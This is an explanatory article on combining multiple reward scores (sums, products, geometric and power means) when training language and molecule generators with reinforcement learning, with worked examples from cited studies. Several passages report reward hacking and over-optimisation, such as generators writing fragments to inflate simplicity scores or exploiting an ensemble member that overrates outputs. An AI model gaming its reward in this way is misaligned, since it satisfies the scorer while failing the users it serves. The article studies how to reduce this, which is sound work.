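# Combining reward models by product or weighted geometric mean when training a sequence generator

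## What is combined, and the two ways of combining it

Multiplicative reward combination is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a model learns from a numerical reward for what it produces. It applies when an output has to be good in several respects. For example, a chatbot's answer should be helpful and harmless, and a candidate drug should dissolve well and bind to its target. A separate function scores each quality, but the usual training algorithms accept only one number per output, so developers have to combine the scores, most often as a weighted sum. The alternative is to multiply the scores or take their weighted geometric mean, so that an output with one very poor score gets a low reward even if its other scores are high.

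### The generator and its reward models

The model being trained is a sequence generator. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) defines sequence generation as producing a sequence of tokens from a given context. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character, and the context may be a question, a sentence to translate or the text so far. Molecules can be generated the same way, because chemists can write them as strings in a notation called SMILES, in which ethanol is CCO. In reinforcement learning, the generator is called a policy. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens written so far, an action as the choice of the next token, and the policy as the model's probability distribution over that choice.

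A reward model is a function, usually learned, that scores a finished output on one quality. For text, it usually learns from pairwise choices. Human annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers then fit a function r under the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning:

$$P(y^{+} \text{ beats } y^{-} \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

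Here x is the prompt and y⁺ and y⁻ are the two responses. Rewards of 3 and 1 predict that the first response wins with probability σ(2), about 0.88, and so do rewards of −7 and −9. The choices therefore determine only the differences between rewards, not their level. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the predictions unchanged. Such a shift is harmless when rewards are summed, because the total for every response to the prompt moves by the same amount. When rewards are multiplied, however, a response with rewards of −2 and −3 scores 6, higher than a response with rewards of 1 and 2, which scores 2. The scores therefore need a common scale from 0 to 1 before they are multiplied.

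A single reward is seldom enough to train a generator. Wang and colleagues fitted one reward model to human choices about helpfulness and another to choices about harmlessness, two qualities that don't always occur together. A canned refusal such as "I can't answer that" is harmless but gives no help. *Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design* (Sundin, Voronov and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a drug discovery project that needs both solubility and metabolic stability, where increasing solubility can reduce metabolic stability.

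Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *Keep it Simple*, trained a generator to rewrite news paragraphs in plainer English, with rewards for fluency, simplicity and salience (keeping the content of the original). They also give examples of what the generator wrote when they left out one reward. Without the fluency reward, it produced short fragments full of stray full stops, which raise the simplicity score. Without the salience reward, it dropped facts, such as the name of the planet Mars. Without the simplicity reward, the rewrite was harder to read than the original. The system also has rule-based checks that return 1 or 0, including a brevity check that requires the output to be between 0.6 and 1.5 times as long as the original. In coding and mathematics, an automatic test of whether the answer is correct often serves as this kind of check.

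### How the combined reward steers training

During training the generator writes outputs, the reward functions score them, and an update makes the better-scoring outputs more likely. Left unchecked, this process tends to end in reward hacking, because a learned reward model is reliable only for outputs that resemble its training data. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the model it started from. With R for the combined reward, π₀ for the starting policy and β for the strength of the charge, training looks for the policy π that maximises

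$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[R(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The KL divergence in the second term is the average, over outputs drawn from π, of log(π/π₀). If one writes this average out and collects the terms, the whole expression becomes a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and one particular policy:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

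A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the optimum. Real training only approximates π*, which is the starting policy with each output's probability multiplied by exp(reward / β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose two outputs are initially equally likely and earn combined rewards of 0.5 and 0.3. With β = 0.1, the optimum makes the better one exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. With β = 1, the factor is only 1.2. This factor depends on the difference between the rewards, so a combining rule that stretches or shrinks differences will change the trained policy even if it ranks the outputs in the same order. Molecule generators work on a closely related principle. *Reinvent 4* (Loeffler, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source program that trains towards a target equal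 to the starting model's log-probability plus a constant times the score, where the constant corresponds to 1/β.

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a widely used training algorithm that adds a step between the reward and the update. For each prompt it samples a group of outputs and replaces each reward by a group-normalised advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

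Four outputs with rewards 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7 get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and every token in an output gets that output's advantage. Shen and colleagues note that dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward. Rewards ten times smaller would give the same four advantages. When all outputs in a group earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Laban and colleagues used a simpler, related method that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

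Best-of-k sampling involves no training. The generator produces k outputs for a prompt, the reward functions score them, and the user receives the one with the highest combined reward. Only the order of the combined rewards matters, so combining rules that rank the outputs the same way will select the same output.

### Adding and multiplying

Let s₁ to sₙ be the scores of one output, each between 0 and 1, and let w₁ to wₙ be positive weights that sum to 1. The formulas for the combined reward are:

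$$\text{weighted sum} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i s_i$$

$$\text{product} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

$$\text{weighted geometric mean} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,w_i}$$

With equal weights, the weighted geometric mean of n scores is the n-th root of their product. It ranks outputs as the product does, but the gap between the two values grows with the number of scores. For example, three scores of 0.8 have a product of 0.51 and a geometric mean of 0.8. The logarithm of the weighted geometric mean is the weighted sum of the logarithms of the scores, so multiplying scores amounts to adding them on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 0.1 to 0.2 is as long as the step from 0.5 to 1. The weighted geometric mean never exceeds the weighted sum of the same scores, and equals it only when all the scores are the same.

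The difference is easiest to see with two rewards of equal weight, say helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Scores | Weighted sum | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| (1.0, 0.0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum gives all three outputs the same reward. Under the geometric mean, the balanced output keeps its 0.5, the lopsided one falls to 0.3, and the one with a zero score gets 0, so a single zero vetoes an output completely. The first two rows give the pair of rewards from the KL example. With β = 0.1, if those two outputs were equally likely at the start, the geometric mean makes the balanced one about 7.4 times as likely as the lopsided one, whereas the weighted sum leaves their relative odds unchanged.

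The two rules also reward improvements differently. If either score of the output at (0.9, 0.1) rises by 0.1, the equally weighted sum rises from 0.50 to 0.55. The geometric mean rises from 0.30 to 0.32 if the high score improves, and to 0.42 if the low one does.

Wang and colleagues construct a similar tie with Bradley-Terry rewards. One response beats a reference answer with probability 0.9 on each of two qualities. A rival response wins with probability 0.99 on one quality and only 0.45 on the other. The raw rewards of the two responses add up to the same total, because the very large reward for going from 0.9 to 0.99 pays for the loss elsewhere. If one multiplies the probabilities instead, the even response gets 0.81 and its rival 0.45, a ratio of about 1.8. (In training, Wang and colleagues add the logarithms of these probabilities, a step known as the log-sigmoid transformation.)

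### Where multiplied rewards come from

The idea is much older than language models. Engineers in industry have long had to choose process settings that make a product meet several specifications. Kuhn (2016), in *The desirability Package*, credits Harrington, writing in 1965, with converting every measurement to a scale from 0 to 1 and combining the results by a geometric mean. Derringer and Suich supplied the simple conversion functions that became popular after 1980. According to *Multiple responses*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the method is based on the idea that a product with one quality outside its desired limits is completely unacceptable.

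Derringer and Suich's example was a compound for tyre treads, with targets for abrasion, stiffness, stretch and hardness. The best recipe scored 0.34, 1.0, 0.49 and 0.76 on the four, and NIST gives its overall desirability as 0.596. A plain average would have been 0.65. The four scores differ widely, so a geometric mean does not force them to be equal, but a low score pulls it down more than it would a plain average.

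Bargaining theory offers a separate argument for using a product. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what deal two rational people should expect to reach, and set each person's utility at zero if they do not cooperate. He assumed, among other things, that they would never settle for a deal if another was better for both, and that people in symmetrical positions would gain equally. Together, his assumptions imply that they should choose the deal with the largest product of their gains.

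In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter a handful of goods, and the solution gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. Other deals have a higher total, 18 instead of 17, and one of these gives Bill all 18 and Jack nothing. That deal has the same sum as fairer ones that total 18, but its product is zero. Doubling all of Bill's utilities would double every product, so the same deal would still have the highest one. This matters for reward models because their units are often arbitrary. Moving the zero point, however, can change which deal has the highest product.

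Chemists adopted desirability functions from industrial statistics. *Quantitative estimation of pesticide-likeness for agrochemical discovery*, for example, applies Harrington's approach to molecular properties and combines them by the geometric mean. Generators that write molecules as strings adopted the same method for their training reward. Sundin and colleagues describe the weighted geometric mean and the weighted sum as the two usual options in the program REINVENT, and version 4 still has both, according to Loeffler and colleagues. *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models* (2026) trains REINVENT 4 with the geometric mean and gives every component a weight of 1.

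For text simplification, Laban and colleagues multiplied all their rewards, reasoning that a product drops sharply when any single component does, which keeps the generator from settling on trivial solutions that satisfy only some of the rewards. If one rule-based check fails, the whole reward is zero. *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) had earlier used a weighted sum of simplicity, relevance and fluency for the same task. Comparing their results would reveal little about the effect of multiplication, because the two systems differ in many other ways. For example, only the earlier one needed human-written simplifications to compute its reward.

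*Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), or GMPO, is a variant of GRPO whose name could be confused with the methods described here. It takes a geometric mean over the tokens of a single output, not over rewards. For each token, GRPO divides the policy's current probability by the probability when the output was sampled. One extreme ratio can produce a very large update, and GMPO's geometric mean reduces this effect. For three tokens with ratios of 1, 1 and 8, the ordinary mean is 3.3 and the geometric mean is 2. The formula in *Adapt to Thrive! Adaptive Power-Mean Policy Optimization for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that GMPO then multiplies this mean by the output's advantage. By that stage, the separate rewards have already been combined into one number, so a developer can run GMPO on a weighted sum of rewards, or ordinary GRPO on their weighted geometric mean.

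## Deciding whether one good score may make up for a bad one

Adding and multiplying differ in how far a good score on one quality can make up for a bad score on another. Under a weighted sum, a gain in one score always offsets a loss in another at a fixed rate. Under a geometric mean, the lower the bad score falls, the larger the gain needed to offset a further loss, and a score of zero makes the combined score zero regardless of the others. Whether that is desirable depends on what the scores measure.

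### What a gain in each score is worth

The marginal value of a score is the increase in the combined reward per unit of improvement in that score while the others stay the same. For the weighted sum S, it is simply the weight. For the weighted geometric mean G, one can start from the logarithm, log G = Σ wᵢ log sᵢ. Differentiating both sides with respect to sᵢ gives (1/G) · ∂G/∂sᵢ = wᵢ/sᵢ, and therefore

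$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial s_i} = w_i, \qquad \frac{\partial G}{\partial s_i} = \frac{w_i\,G}{s_i}$$

When the scores are 0.9 and 0.1 with equal weights, their geometric mean G is 0.3. The marginal value of a score, meaning the rate at which G rises as that score rises, is 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.17 for the high score and 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.1 = 1.5 for the low one, a ratio of 9. Under the weighted sum, both marginal values are 0.5, so training will favour whichever score is easier to raise. The plain product also gives a ratio of 9, because the marginal value of each score is the other score, which is 0.1 for the high score and 0.9 for the low one.

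Compensation under the geometric mean also has a limit, because no score can exceed 1. If an output scores 0.5 on both qualities and one score drops to 0.3, the other must rise to 0.83 to keep the geometric mean at 0.5, but only to 0.7 to keep the same sum. If one score drops to 0.25, the other must rise to 1. Below 0.25, no score on the other quality can bring the geometric mean back to 0.5, whereas a perfect score can keep the sum the same even if the other score is zero.

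In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) treat the scores as benefits to different users and prefer rules that satisfy the Pigou-Dalton principle from economics. Under this principle, a transfer from a better-off user to a worse-off one raises the combined score as long as it does not reverse their positions. For example, changing the scores from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.2) leaves the arithmetic mean at 0.5 but raises the geometric mean from 0.3 to 0.4.

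In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) argue that addition has the same weaknesses in language model training. A sum is insensitive to a single critically low reward, and it keeps giving credit for gains in rewards that are already satisfactory. They still add the rewards, but change how much each gain counts. Above a threshold they take the logarithm of the reward, so that further gains count for less and less, and below it they double the slope. They applied this to the harmlessness reward of a two-billion-parameter model and added the unchanged helpfulness reward.

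A larger language model then compared the answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, the new model won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. The logarithm contributed little, and the steeper slope at the low end mattered more. But the plain sum gave both rewards a weight of 1, so a larger weight on harmlessness might have produced some of the same gain.

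### Outputs that no weighted sum ranks first

Suppose a generator can write three outputs for a prompt, with scores of (1, 0.1), (0.1, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). Let w be the weight of the first score and 1 − w the weight of the second. The weighted sums are 0.1 + 0.9w, 1 − 0.9w and 0.45. The first two add up to 1.1, so the larger is at least 0.55, and the balanced output cannot rank first at any w. The product ranks it first, with 0.2025 against 0.1 for each of the others. The weighted geometric mean also ranks it first when w is between about 0.35 and 0.65.

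All three outputs are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no available output is better on one quality without being worse on the other, and together they form the trade-off frontier. When they are plotted with one score on each axis, the balanced output lies in a dent in this frontier, below the straight line that joins the other two. Points with the same weighted sum also lie on a straight line, which moves in from the top right as the sum decreases. This line always reaches one of the two end outputs before the balanced one, so no choice of weights gives the balanced output the highest sum.

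*An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) explains the failure of weighted sums in this way and uses a product of powers instead. Points with the same product lie on a hyperbola, which curves into the dent but cannot reach every solution. For example, if the balanced output scored (0.3, 0.3), no weighted geometric mean would rank it first, because one of the lopsided outputs would always score at least 0.316. Only a stricter rule, such as taking the lower of the two scores, would rank the balanced output first.

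Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested weighted sums on a frontier with a dent. In their task, a submarine looks for treasure, and the more valuable treasures are farther away. There are ten Pareto-optimal solutions. Training with 11 different weightings of a sum found only the two extremes, the nearest treasure and the most valuable one. The Chebyshev method, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best known value of any objective, found three. An algorithm that keeps a set of trade-offs instead of combining the objectives found nine. In a second task, with three objectives and a frontier of unknown shape, the sum found more solutions than the Chebyshev method. The experiment confirms the weakness of sums, but it did not test a product. It also shows that a rule that can find solutions in a dent in theory may not find them in training.

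Dents in the frontier matter only where the qualities conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which optimises the software that surrounds an AI agent, reports narrow frontiers on its benchmarks. In the last round of one search, a single candidate was best on both objectives. When that happens, every combining rule with positive weights ranks that candidate first.

In the three-output example, the generator does not have to settle on one output. If it writes (1, 0.1) half the time and (0.1, 1) the other half, its average scores are (0.55, 0.55), which is better on both qualities than the balanced output. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal combination of average scores when a policy may randomise, because mixing makes the set of achievable averages convex. Sums can miss Pareto-optimal solutions when the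 policy must always make the same choice. Best-of-k sampling is similar, since it has to pick one output from a fixed set.

A weighted sum is therefore a good way to maximise average scores, but a user receives only one output. Fan and colleagues compare a policy that produces (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability and a policy that always produces slightly less than (0.5, 0.5). The first has better average scores, and the geometric mean of those averages is 0.5, yet each of its outputs has a geometric mean of zero. They therefore compute the geometric mean for each outcome before averaging, which ranks the second policy higher. The training objective described earlier also combines each output's scores before taking the expectation.

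If the three outputs are equally likely before training and β is 0.1, the KL-penalised optimum for the equally weighted sum gives the balanced output a probability of 16% and each of the other two 42%. The optimum for the geometric mean gives the balanced output 66% and each of the others 17%. The average score on each quality is 0.53 under the sum and 0.48 under the geometric mean. A developer who looks only at these averages would conclude that multiplying had made the model worse at everything, although it writes the balanced answer about four times as often.

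### Between the sum and the minimum

The arithmetic and geometric means belong to a family called the power means, which differ only in an exponent p:

$$M_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, s_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

The formula gives the weighted sum when p = 1 and the harmonic mean when p = −1. It is undefined at p = 0, but its value approaches the weighted geometric mean as p approaches 0. As p goes to minus infinity, the value approaches the lowest score. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, use the equally weighted version to compare policies that affect several groups of people, and note that the value for given scores never rises as p falls.

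The marginal value of a score is wᵢ(M_p / sᵢ)^(1−p), which gives the two earlier formulas at p = 1 and p = 0. When two equally weighted scores are 0.9 and 0.1, a small gain in the low score raises M_p by 9^(1−p) times as much as an equal gain in the high one.

| Mean | p | (0.9, 0.1) | (1, 0.1) | (0.45, 0.45) | Value of a gain in the low score relative to the high one, at (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
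| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Geometric | 0 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 9 |
| Harmonic | −1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 81 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 | only the low score counts |

Lowering p reduces how much a good score can make up for a bad one. Fan and colleagues point out that for any p below 1, an equally weighted power mean also satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle. A score of zero completely vetoes an output only when p is 0 or less. With p = 0.5, an output with scores of 1 and 0 still earns 0.25, which may suit a developer who wants to discourage failures without treating all outputs with a zero as equally bad.

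The minimum uses only the lowest score, so it gives (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1) the same reward, and a policy gets no extra reward for raising the first score unless the second rises too. The geometric mean gives the two pairs 0.3 and 0.1. It is also the only power mean whose ranking stays the same when the units of one score change, as in Nash's barter example.

The best output can change abruptly as p varies. In the three-output example, the balanced output overtakes the lopsided ones when p falls below about 0.57. Kim and colleagues warn that small changes in p can lead to very different policies, and they propose computing a small set of policies that covers the whole range of p. In a healthcare example, three policies were enough to reach at least 60% of the best attainable value at every p. The people responsible can then compare the policies' results instead of debating the value of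 p.

Developers of language models have explored little of this range. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) reports that nearly all earlier work on training with several human-preference rewards used a linear sum. The paper applies the weighted power mean and interprets p as a degree of fairness between objectives, with the minimum for someone who wants a model with no obvious drawback.

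### When the qualities can replace one another

Adding scores is right when a gain on one quality makes up for a loss on another. Suppose a generator writes programs, and two scores measure the savings in processor time and in memory, scaled so that equal scores save equal amounts of money. Only the total saving matters to the owner, so balance between the scores has no benefit. A program at (0.9, 0.2) saves more than one at (0.5, 0.5), and the average ranks it higher, at 0.55 against 0.5. The geometric mean ranks it lower, at 0.42 against 0.5, and so favors the more expensive program.

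The same reward can contain both kinds of quality. A program that gives wrong results is useless however cheaply it runs, so the developer can add the two savings scores and multiply the total by a correctness score. A correct program at (0.9, 0.2) then earns 0.55 and an incorrect one earns 0. (Gates, which pay out secondary rewards only as far as a primary one is earned, extend this idea.)

### Several models of one quality

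There is also a strong case for adding scores when several reward models, called an ensemble, estimate the same quality. The models disagree because some are wrong, and averaging lets independent errors cancel. Suppose four of five models score an answer correctly and the fifth makes a large mistake. The table shows the result under four rules, one of which subtracts half the variance of the scores from their mean.

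| Correct score | The five scores | Mean | Mean minus half the variance | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

A rule that punishes low scores does badly when a reward model mistakenly scores an output too low, and well when it mistakenly scores one too high. If both kinds of mistake mattered equally, the arithmetic mean would be the natural choice. But training favors outputs with high rewards, so it tends to find the ones a model scores too high, which is the argument for a more cautious rule.

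*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of that argument. A reward model with seven billion parameters labelled pairs of answers in place of human judges. The researchers trained five much smaller reward models on these labels, with the same data and settings but different random seeds. In one version, they reversed 25% of the labels because human annotators often disagree. They compared the mean of the five scores, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

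With best-of-k sampling from up to 12,500 answers, all three rules beat the average single reward model on the large model's score, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, however, the mean led to over-optimisation, where selecting harder for the combined reward eventually lowered the large model's score. The two cautious rules avoided this. With PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

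Coste and colleagues explain that a single model that overrates an output is enough to raise the mean, so the policy can exploit it. During PPO training with noisy labels, the variance between the five models grew about 2.5-fold when the reward was their mean score, but only by about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty.

Later work has found the choice of rule less important. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared the mean, the median, the mean minus the standard deviation, and the minimum on three tasks, two of which used human preference data. The differences were small, and the mean was usually at or near the top. The minimum did worse overall, although the cautious rules were slightly ahead for smaller reward models on one summarisation task. They also point out that a minimum is meaningless if each Bradley-Terry model has its own arbitrary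 offset for a prompt, and they changed how they trained their reward models to prevent this.

Pretraining the reward models separately made more difference. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and built a reward model from each. Summaries selected by this ensemble's mean score beat the starting policy's summaries in 90% of comparisons. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared one pretrained model, and single reward models averaged 85.3%.

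Even in the more diverse ensemble, the reward models made some of the same errors. After training for helpfulness, the generator wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data. After training for summary quality, its summaries were twice as long. All the reward models gave higher scores to outputs with these features, so no rule for combining the scores could have corrected the error.

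Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this limit into a formula. If J models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then

$$\text{variance of the mean's error} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

With five models and uncorrelated errors, the variance falls to 0.2σ². With a correlation of 0.5 it falls only to 0.6σ², and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5σ². In one audit, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Agreement between the models doesn't show that their scores are correct, because a shared error doesn't affect the differences between the scores.

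Afrin and Shihab also compared six rules for using five judges' scores to choose the best of 32 answers to each school-level maths problem. The mean selected a correct answer for 10% of the 120 test problems. The minimum and the variance-penalised mean each did so for 10.8%, one problem more, and the best single judge for 7.5%. The generator was so weak that only 41% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, so the test could have missed a modest difference between the rules.

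Two other papers support the same conclusion. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the reward models have no systematic bias, training on an ensemble of n models approaches the best possible result at a rate of 1/√n. If they share a bias, training approaches the policy that is best for the biased average. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the judgements of several evaluators had a smoother reward curve than one trained with a single evaluator, but it collapsed in the same way. Late in training, the ensemble's reward kept rising while accuracy on maths problems fell.

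When several reward models score the same quality, the plain mean is therefore a reasonable default. A variance penalty is a sensible precaution when the labels are noisy and the models differ only in their random seeds. None of these ensemble experiments tested a geometric mean, which lies between the mean and the minimum.

The argument that averaging cancels errors does not apply to reward models that measure different qualities. When a helpfulness model gives an answer 0.9 and a harmlessness model gives it 0.1, both scores may be right, leaving no error to cancel. A developer who has several models for each quality can average the scores within each quality, then multiply the averages. For example, harmlessness scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 average to 0.2, and the geometric mean of that average and a helpfulness score of 0.9 is 0.42. Multiplying all four scores would count harmlessness three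 times, a common problem with redundant models.

### A test for each quality

A developer can decide by asking, for each quality, whether an output that fails it completely but is perfect on the rest would be acceptable. If so, the score can go into a sum; if not, it should multiply the others. Most people would accept a program that runs slowly but not one that gives wrong results. A candidate drug is useless if it dissolves perfectly but does not bind to its target, or binds perfectly but does not dissolve, so both scores belong in the product, which then works much like a logical AND.

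Whether one good score may make up for a bad one can depend on the prompt, and a product is not automatically safer than a sum. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous. A refusal scores 0.05 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and a partly harmful answer scores 0.6 and 0.3. The equally weighted sum ranks the refusal first, at 0.53 against 0.45. The geometric mean ranks the harmful answer first, at 0.42 against 0.22, because the refusal's helpfulness score is so close to zero. A symmetric product of the two scores is the wrong rule for such prompts, because a harmlessness score of zero should rule out an output but a helpfulness score of zero should not.

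## Putting the scores on a scale that can be multiplied

Raw rewards cannot be multiplied directly, because many are negative and two negative rewards have a positive product. The geometric mean can also be undefined, because a negative number has no real square root. A developer could add a constant to make every reward positive, but the choice of constant can determine which output scores highest.

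### Units and zero points

The table shows two outputs, A and B, with two rewards each. In the second row, both outputs have gained 10 on the first reward. In the third, the second reward is ten times larger because its unit has changed.

| Change | Output A | Output B | Sums | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 4) | (3, 2) | 5 and 5 | 4 and 6 |
| 10 added to the first reward | (11, 4) | (13, 2) | 15 and 15 | 44 and 26 |
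| Second reward multiplied by 10 | (1, 40) | (3, 20) | 41 and 23 | 40 and 60 |

The shift, which is arbitrary in a Bradley-Terry model, keeps the sums tied but reverses the order of the products. The change of unit breaks the tie between the sums but leaves the ratio of the products at 1.5. Rankings by product can therefore change under a shift but not under a change of unit, and the reverse holds for rankings by sum.

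*Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation. Mapping Evaluation Measures to Interval Scales* (2021) shows the same thing with temperature readings from Paris and Rome. Rome has the higher arithmetic mean in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. The geometric mean is higher for Paris in Celsius (5.40 against 5.27) but higher for Rome in Fahrenheit (48.17 against 46.74). The order changes because the two scales put zero in different places, so the geometric mean can't be used to tell which city is warmer.

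In measurement theory, a ratio scale, such as weight, has an arbitrary unit, while an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, also has an arbitrary zero point. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, cite a theorem about combining quantities on independent ratio scales into a value that is also on a ratio scale. If changing the units of the inputs can change only the unit of the result, the only continuous rules are products of powers, which include the weighted geometric mean. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which combines the preferences of several people, gives a matching result from welfare economics. Within the standard family of welfare functions, only the product is independent of each person's unit, and only the sum is independent of each person's zero.

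Several papers give independence from units as a reason to multiply rewards. Fan and colleagues point out that developers then don't have to tune the relative scales of their rewards. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) tries several rules for combining the scores of 12 preference models and lists this property as one advantage of the geometric mean. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trains a model to give answers that are both good and different from one another. It multiplies a quality reward by a diversity score between 0 and 1, because in a sum the reward with the larger scale could dominate.

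None of this solves the problem of the zero point. Suppose two bad answers both have a quality reward of −2, and their diversity scores are 0.9 and 0.1. Their products are −1.8 and −0.2, so the more repetitive answer gets the higher reward. Units can matter in training as well. Multiplying one score by 10 makes every difference between products ten times larger, which has the same effect as a KL penalty ten times weaker. (Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, cancels this.)

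Bradley-Terry rewards suit addition because their unit is fixed, with a difference of 1 always meaning odds of about 2.7 to 1, while their zero is arbitrary. Multiplying e^r₁ by e^r₂ gives e^(r₁+r₂), which ranks outputs exactly as the sum does, although exponentiating makes every factor positive and turns an arbitrary shift in the rewards into a harmless change of unit. A product that behaves differently from the sum needs a meaningful zero point. In Nash's bargaining problem, this is what each person gets if there is no deal, and *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* describes a version of its method that subtracts such a baseline from each person's reward. Subtraction removes the arbitrary shift, but an output below the baseline still gets a negative number.

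### Scoring an output against a reference

Wang and colleagues solve both problems by turning each reward into a probability. They start from what training is supposed to achieve. Let G be the event that a response is good in some respect. The trained model should write what the starting policy π₀ would write if one kept only its good responses. By Bayes' rule, that distribution is proportional to π₀(y | x) · P(G | x, y). An exponent controls how strongly training should favour good responses:

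$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,P(G\mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$$

Training with a KL penalty of strength β moves the policy towards π₀ · exp(u/β), where u is the reward. The two expressions are the same if u = log P(G | x, y), so the right reward is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good.

It remains to define "good". A Bradley-Terry model can only compare responses, so Wang and colleagues call a response good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference output. With r_ref(x) for the reward of that reference output, this gives

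$$s(x,y)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big),\qquad u(x,y)=\log s(x,y)$$

If the reward model adds an arbitrary amount to the reward of every response to a prompt, it adds the same amount to r_ref, and the two cancel. The score s lies between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 when the response's reward equals r_ref. For example, a response with a raw reward of −1 and a reference value of −3 has a margin of 2 and a score of 0.88.

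The logarithm of this score rises by almost 1 for each unit of raw reward when the response is far below the reference, by 0.5 per unit at the reference, and by almost nothing far above it. Wang and colleagues compare two responses that beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. If both are equally likely before training and β is 1, training on the raw rewards makes the second about 10 times as likely as the first, while training on the log score makes it 1.01 times as likely. They doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart, so a factor of 10 would mostly amplify noise.

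The reference value should represent a good response that the model can actually produce, in a range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used the reward of canned refusals. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting policy and estimated the 85th percentile of their rewards. They then trained two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the rewards from the prompt alone. If the rewards are normally distributed, the mean plus 0.7 standard deviations is roughly the 75th percentile. With a predicted mean of −1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the reference value at that percentile is −0.64. A response with a reward of 0.4 then has a margin of 1.04 and a score of 0.74.

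Reference values also affect how much training focuses on each quality. Suppose a response exceeds its helpfulness reference by 2 and exactly meets its harmlessness reference. The log score then rises at a rate of 0.12 per unit of raw reward for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, so training concentrates on harmlessness. Raising the helpfulness reference by 2 makes the two rates equal. If the references are so high that every response falls far short of them, the log scores are nearly linear in the raw rewards, and their sum ranks responses much as the sum of the raw rewards does. If the references are too low, the scores approach 1 early and training has little left to improve.

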